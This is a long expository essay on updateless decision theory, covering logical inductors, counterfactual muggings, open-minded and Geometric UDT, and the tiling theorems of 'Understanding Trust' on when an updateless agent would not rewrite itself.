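By day 1,000,000 the inductor has computed the digit, and the price of "odd" is close to zero. Following the rule, the agent bets on "even" and wins $100. It also pays Omega $100, because the part of the rule that deals with Omega doesn't depend on the price of "odd". Omega can find out which rule the agent will follow by repeating the 20-day run, without simulating the other 999,980 days.

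### When to stop the short run

According to Demski, the agent learns to pay Omega as long as the market on day *f*(*n*) cannot compute the digit that serves as the coin. If the short run goes on too long, the market has already computed the digit and the agent loses its commitment to pay, but if the run is too short, the agent chooses its policy using unreliable prices.

Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 days, and its market gives games sensible prices from day 50 onwards and settles the digit, which is even, on day 500.

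| Rule for *f*(*n*) | Day on which the agent chooses | What it does | Total days it would need for a 100-day short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm to base 2 | 20 | Follows a policy chosen by poor prices | About 10³⁰ |
| Cube root | 100 | Pays | 1,000,000 |
| Square root | 1,000 | Refuses | 10,000 |

On day 20 the market might, for no good reason, give an 80% chance to a No-mega who rewards people for refusing to pay, and the agent would then choose to refuse. On day 1,000 it would refuse because it knew the digit was even. Only the cube root gives the result the agent would want on day 100, and Demski's procedure gives no reason to choose the cube root. If the market settled the digit on day 30, no stopping day would work, because the prices are not sensible until day 50.

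A slower-growing *f* lets the agent commit on easier coins, but the agent must then run much longer in total before its policies become reasonable. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that accepts muggings on easy coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He complains that the procedure gives no guidance on where to stop.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* raises the same difficulty with prime numbers. If Omega's mugging depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, how many heuristics for recognising primes should the agent use before it decides? Suppose a fixed program has produced a 100-digit number. Omega wants $100 if the number is not prime, and if it is prime, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. About one in 230 numbers of this length is prime, so the value of paying changes as the agent checks more:

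| What the agent has worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its length | 0.43% | −$56 |
| It is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is also not a multiple of 3 | 1.30% | +$32 |
| It is also not a multiple of 5 | 1.63% | +$65 |
| A full test shows that it is not prime | 0% | −$100 |

An agent refuses if it chooses its policy after the first or second step, pays if it chooses after the third or fourth, and refuses if it finishes the test. In each case it reasons correctly from what it has worked out so far. Demski wrote in the same discussion that there is no apparent "line in the sand" between being too updateless and not being updateless enough.

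A commenter there thought that updatelessness would be easy to program if an inductor could quickly tell which coins are hard. The agent would spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor program that looks good by the inductor's prices, and then run it. Someone replied that a program chosen so quickly could be terrible, and that how to balance the two dangers still needed explaining. Because the time is fixed, the choice of program also never improves, however much computing power the agent later has.

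Commenters on Demski's original post made other suggestions. Stuart Armstrong proposed looking for muggings at the very beginning and deciding what to do as soon as one is detected. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would not be good enough to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed an extra stage, in which an even shorter run decides how to use the short run. With a million days and base-2 logarithms, the first decision would come on about day 4. Soto replied that each added stage gives more protection against learning too much too soon, but also more power to a very early and possibly silly market.

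### Problems it solves and one it doesn't

Early policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem called *Agent Simulates Predictor*. The predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out what the predictor put in the boxes. An agent that acts on its latest prices would take both boxes if it worked out that box B was full, so the predictor leaves box B empty. But if the agent chooses its policy after a run short enough for the predictor to repeat, the early market prices will imply an expected payoff of $1,000,000 for a policy of taking one box. The agent adopts that policy and keeps to it after calculating what is in the boxes.

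In *XOR blackmail*, a predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has happened, or the agent will pay if it gets the letter. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and the letter asks for $1,000. An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no disaster, so it pays $990 on average. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when there is a disaster, and pays nothing. The disaster is equally likely for both, so the early market gives refusing a higher expected value.

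Demski's flower-planting example shows that the timing problem also applies to facts about the agent itself. A creator runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. It will plant them if it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists. If its creator gave it sensory data or axioms about itself from the start, it may already know that it exists and see no reason to plant them.

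Demski is less sure about the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks the agents might settle on cooperating with a probability slightly above their late estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate. Different stopping times could change their behaviour a great deal.

He is fairly sure that the procedure fails on *Troll Bridge*. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. On rare occasions the agent chooses its policy at random, and if it crosses on one of them, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.

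The sensible policy is to cross, but the agent's reasoning can lead it to stay. Suppose the short run found a proof that crossing earns 0. The agent would then choose to stay, so it would cross only if it were choosing at random. In that case the troll would destroy the bridge, and crossing would earn 0. The agent has now shown that if it can prove that crossing earns 0, then crossing earns 0. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing earns 0, so it stays.

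A slower-growing *f* only delays the discovery of this proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. Demski thought this trader would immediately lose its money in an inductor that becomes certain of anything proved, but agreed that the argument needed more careful checking.

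### A policy that the agent cannot reconsider

Demski calls his procedure a "dirty trick", though it solves more problems than any other he knew of. He was not satisfied with the lack of guidance about *f* or with what the procedure achieves on reflective stability.

He thinks someone could probably prove a limited form of stability. If the chosen policy would otherwise replace itself with another that runs about as fast, it could use the late prices to estimate what the other policy would do and then do that, so it would not need to rewrite itself.

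But the agent chooses its policy once and cannot reconsider it. Suppose that on day 20 it adopts "pay anyone who claims to be Omega", and on day 500,000 it discovers a test that distinguishes Omega from cheats. Unless the policy already provides for such discoveries, the agent will keep paying cheats. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep improving its choice of policy and still be reflectively stable, but he doubted that this approach would lead to one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would keep their way of deciding.

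### Two kinds of gain from ignoring what you know

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski classifies problems by who benefits. He calls Agent Simulates Predictor an *all-upside* case. An agent that takes only one box gets $1,000,000 in the same situation in which it makes the choice, while an agent that takes both gets $1,000. Neither amount depends on the probability anyone once assigned to a digit.

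Counterfactual mugging is a *mixed-upside* case. The agent that pays loses $100, and the gain goes to a possible version of the agent that it no longer believes is real. Whether the policy was worth adopting depends entirely on the prior. With a logical coin, it is also unclear which prior to use, as the prime-number example shows.

The argument from self-modification depends on mixed-upside updatelessness. An agent could be reliable in all-upside cases and still refuse to pay for an even digit, and the AI that writes P would want to replace that agent. A commenter on Demski's post applied the argument to an agent that can rewrite itself the day before a mugging, and concluded that reflective stability requires an agent to be fully updateless. The commenter also concluded that studying unstable theories is a waste of time because an AI won't keep them for long.

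The reply was that it may be impossible to combine full updatelessness with logical induction. The right theory might have to be reflectively stable without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases. Or researchers might have to give up on reflective stability and find another way to get what they wanted from it.

The commenter's argument works well for a known game and a rewrite offered today, but it does not settle which day's prices a designer should use. In the earlier example, an agent following its own expected utility will choose to pay if it gets the offer on day 100 and to refuse if it gets the offer on day 1,000.

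### Inductors that see the digit coming

An agent would not need to choose a stopping day if it had a proper logical prior to return to. A *universal inductor* seems to provide one. It is a logical inductor that sees no theorems and assigns a consistent set of probabilities at every stage. The agent can later condition on mathematical facts, as it would on ordinary evidence, and set them aside when it chooses a policy.

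*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this does not help with digits of pi. A powerful universal inductor favours sequences that a short program can produce, such as the digits of pi. A sequence that matches pi up to a remote position and then differs needs a longer program, because the program must also specify the position. Specifying one position among the first million takes about 20 extra bits. If each extra bit halved the probability, the altered sequence would be about a million times less probable than pi. The inductor would therefore be almost certain of the digit before processing any theorems, and a policy of paying on an even digit would look like a loss of almost exactly $100.

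*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes such an inductor facing a mugging that costs $1 if a remote binary digit of pi is unfavourable to the agent and pays $2 if it is favourable. The inductor is advanced enough to know the digit when it chooses its policy, so it promises to pay only when it knows that the digit is favourable and Omega will never ask for the $1.

Whether the agent collects the $2 depends on how Omega imagines the digit being different. A universal inductor has traders that compute pi by every fast method, including methods nobody has invented yet, methods that work on encrypted data, and methods that check their own work for tampering. As with the program that calculates the digit by two methods, Omega might change some of these calculations and miss the rest. To deceive all the traders, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics.

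The post compares two inductors that both know the true digit of pi, which is the favourable one. In the first, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations Omega fails to alter. These traders still give the true digit inside Omega's simulation, so the inductor promises to pay and gets the reward. In the second, Omega's change affects most of the traders, so the inductor believes the false digit in the simulation, refuses to pay, and gets nothing. The two differ only in how they calculate pi, so the post calls the problem unfair, much as Yudkowsky sets aside games that reward an agent for how it decides. The post concludes that logical updatelessness is more about influencing the predictor's calculation than caring about impossible worlds.

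Two comments on the post weaken this conclusion. One points out that logical muggings were always supposed to involve questions the agent cannot settle in advance, so an inductor that already knows the digit is not facing the original problem. The other describes a mugging in which Omega never has to deceive anyone. While neither Omega nor the agent can compute the digit, Omega estimates the probability *p* that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Once both can compute it, the agent can choose whether to pay the $1 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability *p*.

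An agent that will certainly pay has a *p* of 1, so before anyone knows the digit it can expect

0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50

An agent that acts on its latest beliefs will refuse to pay once it sees an odd digit. Omega can predict this while neither of them knows whether the digit is odd, so it sets *p* to 0 and the agent gets nothing. An agent that chooses its policy while both are still uncertain will choose to pay.

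## Commitments made from poor early beliefs about mathematics

That $4.50 depends on giving even odds to a digit that neither side can compute. Even odds are sensible for a remote digit of pi, but an agent has to do some mathematics before it can know that. An agent that has hardly begun to reason may have no good basis for its probabilities. If it binds its successor anyway, the successor will have to keep the commitment long after it sees how foolish the odds were.

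### Beliefs on the first day

Philosophers often defend the rules of probability by showing that a bookie could profit from anyone who breaks them. Suppose you assign 70% probability to "the digit is even" and 70% to "the digit is odd". The bookie sells you a bet on each for 70 cents, and each bet pays $1 if it wins. You pay $1.40 and get back $1, whatever the digit is.

To do this, the bookie has to know that exactly one of the two statements is true. That is obvious here, but it might take a year to discover that two long formulas contradict each other. A bookie who has computed the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't, however sensible their odds. Demski and colleagues point out that the argument tacitly assumes a bookie who knows exactly as much as you do. This is hard to define for mathematics, where inferences vary in difficulty and there is no sharp line between known and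 unknown.

Garrabrant and colleagues' standard for logical inductors avoids this difficulty only in the long run, so an inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything. Two inductors that agree about everything by day 1,000 might price "the millionth digit is odd" at 50 cents and half a cent on day 1. In Slepnev's game, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 at the first price and minus $49.50 at the second. The first inductor would bind its successor to pay and the second would not, though neither price would have any justification.

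Another inductor might initially price "1 + 1 = 3" at 50 cents and bind its successor to a bargain that depends on it. Dai's worry about having to honour such bargains doesn't apply to an AI that knows some arithmetic when it rewrites itself, but it does apply to an inductor on its first day.

Could the early agent foresee that its beliefs are poor and leave its successor free? It can certainly trust beliefs that it doesn't yet have. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski describes this kind of trust with a formula. If P is the agent's present probability and Q is its later one, the agent trusts its later self about a statement X when

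P(X | Q(X) = *y*) = *y*

For example, if an agent that trusts its later beliefs learned that it would later give a statement X a probability of 70%, it would give X 70% now. But logical inductors come to trust their later probabilities through experience, and they aren't guaranteed to do so on day 1.

This kind of trust also isn't enough to release the successor from its commitments. The AI in Slepnev's game is sure that P will be right about the digit, but it still wants P to pay. It needs a way to separate the early beliefs that P should correct from those P should keep acting on.

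### Watching the coin first

Demski and colleagues show how an updateless agent can make this separation when the uncertainty is about a coin. Omega has a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. You watch some demonstration flips, and then Omega flips the coin once more. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it may give you $100, depending on whether you would have paid on heads.

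In version A, Omega considers what you would have done after the demonstration you actually saw. If *p* is the probability of heads given those flips, paying is worth

$100 × (1 − *p*) − $10 × *p*

This is positive when *p* is below 10/11. Since every bias was equally likely to begin with, *p* is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* flips. After twenty flips, you should therefore pay if fewer than nineteen were heads. If nineteen were heads, *p* is exactly 10/11 and you are indifferent. If all twenty were, *p* is 21/22 and paying loses an expected $5.

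In version B, if the final flip is tails, Omega gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your chance of being willing to pay, averaged over all the demonstrations you might have seen. Twenty heads in a row had a prior probability of 1/21. Being willing to pay after seeing them therefore adds 1/21 to your chance of getting the $100 whenever the final flip is tails, even if the demonstration went differently. So you should pay regardless of which demonstration you saw.

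Compared with refusing, deciding to pay after twenty heads has these effects:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected payoff if you see twenty heads (probability 1/21) | −$5.00 | −$9.33 |
| Change if you see anything else (probability 20/21) | $0 | +$2.49 |
| Average change | −$0.24 | +$1.93 |

The same calculation works for other observations. Let φ be a statement about the agent's policy, such as "I pay after twenty heads", and let *o* stand for each thing the agent might observe. Its expected payoff is a sum over these branches:

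E(U | φ) = Σ P(*o* | φ) × E(U | φ, *o*)

If φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the branches, or on the payoffs in branches other than the agent's own, the agent can ignore the other branches and choose what is best in its own, just as if it had updated on its observation. This is the case in version A. In version B, φ raises the payoff in the other branches, so the agent has to take them into account.

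An updateless agent therefore acts on what it learns unless it thinks its choice affects what happens in cases where it observes something else. In version A, starting out completely ignorant of the coin's bias does it little harm, because its policy lets it use the flips. It remains updateless only about the final flip, whose outcome Omega leaves open when making its prediction.

### What would count as an observation in mathematics

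Demski and colleagues want mathematical uncertainty to work the same way, so that a terrible prior does little damage once the agent has learned more. They do not yet know how to achieve this.

The possible observations of a coin flip form a definite list, but an agent's beliefs about mathematics change as it thinks, often without its proving anything that could go on such a list. For example, it may become more confident in a conjecture after checking a few cases. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole state of belief as its observation, so a policy becomes a function from states of belief to actions.

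At any time, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements. A statement describing all these prices would be far longer than any statement it has priced. The formula for adding up branches needs probabilities for the belief states the inductor might reach, and the inductor therefore doesn't have them.

In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat extended logical induction with rules for such very long statements, so that an agent can treat its later belief states as observations. The agent must still judge what would happen if it took a given action in each state. Demski and colleagues suggest further rules for this. One, from Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general claim should believe every instance of it, however long. For example, an agent that believes Omega rewards every program that pays should believe that Omega rewards a paying program whose description would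 fill a library. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some set of rules like these will be enough.

### Lizard World

Even with such rules, the agent would use its own beliefs to judge which branches its choice affects, and a poor prior may be wrong about this too. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward any agent with an updateful policy. The agent is actually on Earth, where Omega asks it for money. If the lizards' reward is large enough, the agent refuses.

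A probability far below 50% can be enough. Suppose it is one in a million, and the lizards would give $10 billion to an agent that refuses Omega. Refusing is then worth $10,000 in expectation, compared with just under $4,950 for paying. The agent can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards, but it still refuses because it judges policies by its prior, in which its answer to Omega affects what the lizards do.

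Dai objected in the comments that an ordinary updateful agent could have a similar problem if it strongly believed in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski agreed, but thought the problem is significantly worse for updateless agents. An updateful agent that knows it is on Earth can at least stop worrying about lizards. Someone else suggested that worlds that reward a policy might cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem, though he doubted that everything would cancel.

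The example is relevant to mathematics because what a given program would reward is a mathematical question. An inductor that has barely started might assign 50% probability to "this program rewards agents that refuse" for no reason, and make a commitment based on that probability.

### Soto's trade-off

Soto had worked with Demski on a version of updatelessness that used logical inductors, but that version did not specify which information the agent should update on. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that an agent must trade off the benefits of acting on new information against the benefits of keeping its commitments, using only its early beliefs.

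His main example is a game of Chicken between players who can reason about each other. If you are willing to swerve whenever the other player is sure to keep going, the other player has a reason to commit to keep going. You might discover this commitment by thinking a little longer. This gives you a reason to stop thinking and commit first, while your ideas about the other player are still vague, but if both of you do this, you crash.

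Macé and colleagues observe that agents known to be updateless have an advantage in such a race, so the race may push agents to become updateless as early as possible. Agents would then face the most pressure to commit when their beliefs are worst.

One commenter wanted a decision theory under which no information could harm the agent. Soto was fairly sure that only a completely updateless agent would meet this standard, and he thought complete updatelessness was a bad idea.

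The same commenter suggested a different way to play Chicken, in which you offer to toss a coin for who swerves. If the other player has committed to keep going instead, you keep going just often enough that they would have done better to accept the toss. For example, if each player loses 10 in a crash and a player who swerves loses 1, the coin toss loses each player 0.5 on average. If you keep going 6% of the time against a player who refused the toss, they lose 0.6 on average. You lose 1.54 on average, compared with 1 if you simply swerved.

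Soto liked the idea but pointed out that it works only if the other player responds as you hope. They might have a different idea of fairness and punish you for yours. Whether the risk is worth taking depends, again, on your prior.

Soto's argument doesn't prove that the two benefits always conflict. The successor that used the digit to win the stranger's bet and still paid Omega got both benefits, but its designer knew the games and assigned sensible odds. Soto thinks it likely that almost all thinking is mostly safe in practice.

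### Correcting the prior later

Macé and colleagues' open-minded agent corrects its prior when it thinks of a new possibility, then follows the policy it should have chosen at the start. They would like to extend this to agents that discover better principles for setting their priors. This second kind of correction may matter more for mathematics, because a logical inductor can assign a probability to every relevant statement and still assign bad ones.

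Suppose an early agent gave "odd" a probability of 0.5% and so made no commitment to pay. Its successor calculates that the digit is even, but also decides that the early probability should have been 50%. An open-minded successor would pay Omega. Now suppose an early agent gave a random 100-digit number a 50% chance of being prime, when only about one in 230 such numbers is. The policy of paying has an expected value of minus $56 under the corrected prior, so the successor refuses. In both cases, the successor improves the early probability without using the answer.

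It is hard to stop the successor from using the answer. No principle for setting priors would tell it how a coin landed, but standard probability theory requires certainty about every mathematical truth. A successor that adopted this requirement as its principle would "correct" the probability of an odd digit to zero and keep its money. We could allow only principles that the early agent had time to apply, but then we would have to decide whether checking that a number isn't divisible by 3 is part of setting a good prior or of finding out the answer. That decision is much like choosing when to stop the short run. Macé and colleagues say it is unclear whether reasonable principles for setting logical priors exist.

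One possible limit on corrections is a rule philosophers call *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the old possibilities keep their relative odds when an agent thinks of a new one. If the agent gave 60% to one hypothesis and 40% to another, and now gives 50% to a third, the first two fall to 30% and 20%. The rule would stop a successor from using a newly discovered theorem to shift the odds between "even" and "odd", but it would also preserve bad odds. Critics object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

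Open-mindedness can also be unstable. According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded only if open-mindedness takes more computing power, the agent expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to open-minded agents. Others may well respond differently in bargaining, because a fixed plan is easier to predict and so makes a more effective commitment.

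### Letting old commitments lapse

Demski defended open-mindedness with a repeated mugging. Omega comes back every week, always using the same digit, and asks for another $100. Had the digit been favourable, Omega would have given you $10,000 in each week that you would have paid with an unfavourable one. A UDT agent would keep paying forever, because the bargain is as good every week as it was the first time. Demski expected many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week. Several commenters, including Dai, saw nothing wrong with continuing to pay, and Demski later conceded that the example appeals mainly to people who already agree with him.

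He proposes a condition called *Eventual Learning*. At time *t*, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it had at an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. For example, if *f* is the square root and the agent works out the digit on day 100, it will keep paying until day 10,000, when the beliefs it uses to judge policies first include the answer. By then it will also have stopped worrying about any lizards that it ruled out in its first hundred days.

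However, the agent can foresee on day 1 that it will stop paying. If it considers both outcomes for the digit equally likely, each later payment adds $4,950 to the expected value of its policy, ignoring any discount for delay, so it would prefer a successor that never stops paying. Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary critic, who says that any agent that updates has an incentive to make itself updateless.

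Demski replied that nobody, as far as he knew, had proved that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged either. He and his colleagues have since published such proofs for some versions of UDT, under assumptions that include a suitable prior. He also thought an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance, because the prior contains so much nonsense and '"Prior reason" is not the same as "good reason"'.

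This gives a designer a reason not to install a permanent commitment to a bad prior. It doesn't remove the agent's own incentive to make one, because the agent can't tell on day 1 that its reasons are bad. In a game it understands, with odds it has good reason to hold, the agent would still pay to get rid of Eventual Learning.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Preventing any one hypothesis from determining the whole policy also limits the harm from a bad prior. Demski illustrates this with an agent that has $500 and will face five muggings on the same coin. Each payment costs $100 if the coin went against the agent and brings in $10,000 if it didn't. Ordinary UDT pays all five times. Suppose instead that the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases, as a standard model of fair bargaining recommends if both sides get nothing when talks fail. It then pays twice, because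 $20,500 × $300 is larger than the product for any other number of payments.

*Geometric UDT* (2025) is Demski's more definite proposal. The agent looks for policies that do better than an updateful policy under every hypothesis, and chooses the one that maximises the product of the gains. If there is none, it follows the updateful policy. Demski's example is an AI that must find out whether people value puppies or rainbows. It gives the two hypotheses even odds and can easily discover which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Under each hypothesis, what the AI would have done had the other been true matters just as much as what it actually does.

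| Policy | Value if people want rainbows | Value if people want puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Find out, then make what people want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT always makes rainbows, even after it learns that people want puppies. Geometric UDT doesn't, because always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of 90. A commenter thought that rainbows were the right answer, given these assumptions. Demski wanted a guarantee that the AI would serve whatever people really value.

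That guarantee lowers expected value by 5 units under the agent's honest prior, so an agent that still judged successors by that prior would replace the bargain with UDT. An agent following the proposal also refuses to pay in the original mugging. If the two hypotheses are "even" and "odd", paying Omega leaves "even" $100 worse off than the updateful policy, and "odd" has no way to compensate it. The agent would pay if Omega also ran a mirror-image game that asked for money when the digit was odd, because each hypothesis would then gain $9,900.

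### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's post proposed a simpler rule, under which an agent is updateless about what it observes but updates on everything it computes. The agent would pay Omega when a coin lands tails and refuse when it works out that a digit is even. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would not rush to commit first. It also wouldn't need a logical prior good enough to justify binding its later decisions.

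The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose money in logical muggings but saw no reason to expect many of them. Soto agreed that Omega's game would be rare, but thought that bargaining could easily produce equivalent situations and that other agents might profit from keeping logical commitments when this one did not.

He also doubted that there is a sharp line between computing and observing. An agent that reads a digit of pi from a calculator's screen has made an observation, while one that does the calculation itself has not. Under the proposed rule, the first agent might owe Omega $100 until it redid the calculation in its head. The commenter thought the line was clear enough, because we can define an agent by its prior over possible worlds, its observation channel and its internal calculations. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly favours a fixed prior about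 physics and ordinary learning about logic.

The rule would also cost the agent $1,000,000 in Agent Simulates Predictor, because the agent would calculate what is in the boxes and then take both.

The rule is also not reflectively stable, because an agent that follows it and hasn't yet computed the digit would still want a successor that pays Omega. The commenter suggested that the agent could build another agent to keep the commitment, as an evidential agent might use an outside device to bind itself. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose the commitment early, before it had thought much about anything, and so might choose badly.

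## Theorems on when an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged

An updateless agent already does what its earlier self would have wanted to commit it to, so it seems to have no use for commitments. For years this argument was only informal. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove the claim for two versions of UDT, though the results depend heavily on the assumptions. They call the results mathematical sketches and knew of no earlier published proof of this kind for UDT.

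A *tiling theorem* shows that, under stated assumptions, an agent of a given kind has no reason to modify itself into another kind. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains the name by describing an agent that makes a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same, and so on in a repeating pattern.

Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. It ran into the Löbian obstacle, because such an agent cannot prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities, but he did not prove that any particular agent would tile. Demski and colleagues build on his observation.

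### Rewrites and imitations

Suppose an agent can change its own code at noon. An hour later, Omega will toss an ordinary coin and play the usual game, with $10,000 on heads and a request for $100 on tails. The agent's policy has to cover two observations, "it is noon" and "Omega is asking for $100".

In the model, a *self-modifying action* fixes in advance what the agent will do on some other observation. Every such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might solder its own circuits, or only pretend to.

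Any policy that includes rewrites can be turned into an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without them:

1. Find an observation on which the policy calls for a rewrite.
2. Replace the rewrite with its imitation.
3. Write the responses that the rewrite would have forced into the policy, in place of whatever was there.
4. Repeat until no rewrites remain.

Here are three of the agent's possible policies:

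| At noon | When Omega asks | Effective policy | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite itself to pay | Refuse | Imitate the rewrite, then pay | $4,950 |
| Imitate the rewrite | Pay | Imitate the rewrite, then pay | $4,950 |
| Imitate the rewrite | Refuse | Imitate the rewrite, then refuse | $0 |

An agent with the policy in the top row does pay, because the rewrite at noon overrides its refusal.

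The model leaves out much of what makes real self-modification difficult. In the model, rewrites always work, and what they change can't depend on the current policy. The replacement procedure must also end in a single policy, which rules out rewrites that undo each other forever.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

UDT 1.1 compares complete policies by the agent's prior and adopts the best one. If U is the payoff and E is an expected value calculated from the prior, then

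chosen policy = the *π* with the highest E(U | policy = *π*)

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, which Demski and colleagues call *Policy Fairness*: any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected payoff. They think every tiling theorem needs a similar assumption, since otherwise agents could get a lower payoff just for leaving themselves unchanged.

The proof compares any policy that includes a rewrite with its effective policy, which includes no rewrite and, by Policy Fairness, has the same expected payoff. UDT 1.1 also considers the effective policy, so it never strictly prefers the policy with the rewrite. In the table, the agent's expected payoff is $4,950 whether it rewrites itself to pay or simply pays.

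Because the result is a tie, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent rewriting itself. But if rewriting cost even a cent more than imitating the rewritten agent, the agent would leave its code unchanged.

Conversely, a small reward for rewriting would make the agent prefer to rewrite itself. Policy Fairness is a condition on the agent's own expectations, so it can fail even if the real world is fair. Suppose the agent gives a one-in-a-million chance to someone paying $10 to robots that actually alter their circuits. The agent then prefers the rewrite because it is worth a thousandth of a cent more than the imitation. An agent with a broad prior will give many such possibilities a small probability, and the theorem applies only if their effects cancel exactly.

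Bargaining can also make the assumption fail. In McClennen's game, Row trusts Column only if Row can tell that Column is bound to hold back. If Row can recognise a simple lock in Column's code but can't follow Column's reasoning, Column gains by installing the lock, even if Column would have held back without it.

When the assumption holds, the theorem applies whatever the agent's prior is. With a standard prior, the agent is certain of every digit of pi from the start. It refuses to pay Omega if the digit is even, and it doesn't want to become an agent that pays. The proof would also work for an agent whose fixed prior gives the millionth digit a 50% chance of being even. This agent would pay, and it wouldn't want to change either. However, it would have to compare all its policies by that prior at the outset, including its responses to mathematics it hasn't done yet.

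Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for a similar reason. A single calculation settles every response, so the agent has no later decision to trust. In a request for research funding, Demski writes that trusting a process is trivial when you already know its output. He wants tiling theorems to satisfy what he calls the Vingean Principle, that an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting in detail what it will do.

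### Two buttons

UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, because it leaves each decision until the agent faces it. When the agent observes *o*, it does the following:

action = the *a* with the highest E(U | response to *o* = *a*)

It still uses its prior, but it chooses one response at a time and may be uncertain about the others.

This can go wrong when the responses need to be coordinated. In an example from Demski and colleagues, you ask an agent to press a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second try, and ask again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

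Let *g* be the probability it gives to pressing green on the other try, whatever it does on this one. Then

Green: $10 × *g*

Red: $5 × (1 − *g*)

Pressing green is better only if *g* is above one third. If *g* is 20%, green is worth $2 and red $4, so the agent presses red. If it reasons the same way on both tries, it gets $5 instead of $10. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing whole policies. UDT 1.0 would also press green if nobody told it which try it was on, because its one response would then decide both presses.

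Now suppose that on the first try the agent can also change its code so that it will press green on the second. Pressing green and making this change is worth $10. An agent with a *g* of 20% will do both, and so will an agent with a *g* of 90%, because pressing green without the change is worth only $9 to the latter. An agent has a reason to rewrite itself whenever it is less than certain that it will press green on the second try.

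The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such doubts by assumption. *Policy Coordination* requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some rewrite. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is just as good overall as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, imitating the rewrite must then look at least as good as making it, which contradicts the strict preference.

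In the button game, an agent with a *g* of 90% violates Policy Coordination because it values the rewrite at $10 and an ordinary green press at $9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that already trust themselves. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and complain that it does not explain how an agent could come to trust its own decisions.

### Trusting a choice not yet made

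Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 has the agent reason about how it will decide. It needs five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each rewrite fixes exactly one response, to some other observation, and that response is not itself a rewrite.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* A rewrite is worth the same as imitating it when the agent is going to give the forced response anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that scores highest. The agent considers pairs of responses, one to each of two observations. It expects to do at least as well if its later response is *whichever one belongs to the best pair* as it would with the best pair named outright.
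- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know what the rule will tell it to do.

The proof starts with the value of an arbitrary rewrite and ends with the value of the best ordinary action, and the value never decreases from one step to the next. From the third line of the table on, the response "now" can be anything except a rewrite.

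| What the agent is valuing | Compared with the line above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rewrite now, which forces a certain response later | | |
| Imitating the rewrite now, given that it will respond that way later anyway | Equal | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| The best pair of responses, one now and one later | At least as high | No other pair is better |
| The best response now, given that the later one is whichever belongs to the best pair | At least as high | Faith in Joint Argmax |
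| The best response now, given that the later one is whichever looks best on its own | Equal | Action Coordination |
| The best response now | Equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

So the rewrite is worth no more than the best ordinary response, and the agent has no reason to prefer it.

The button game shows what the last three assumptions exclude. An agent that is almost certain it will press red on the second try violates Action Coordination, because the later press that looks best on its own is red, while the best pair is two greens. The agent rewrites itself because its best ordinary press, red, is worth about $5, while the rewrite guarantees two green presses and so is always worth $10.

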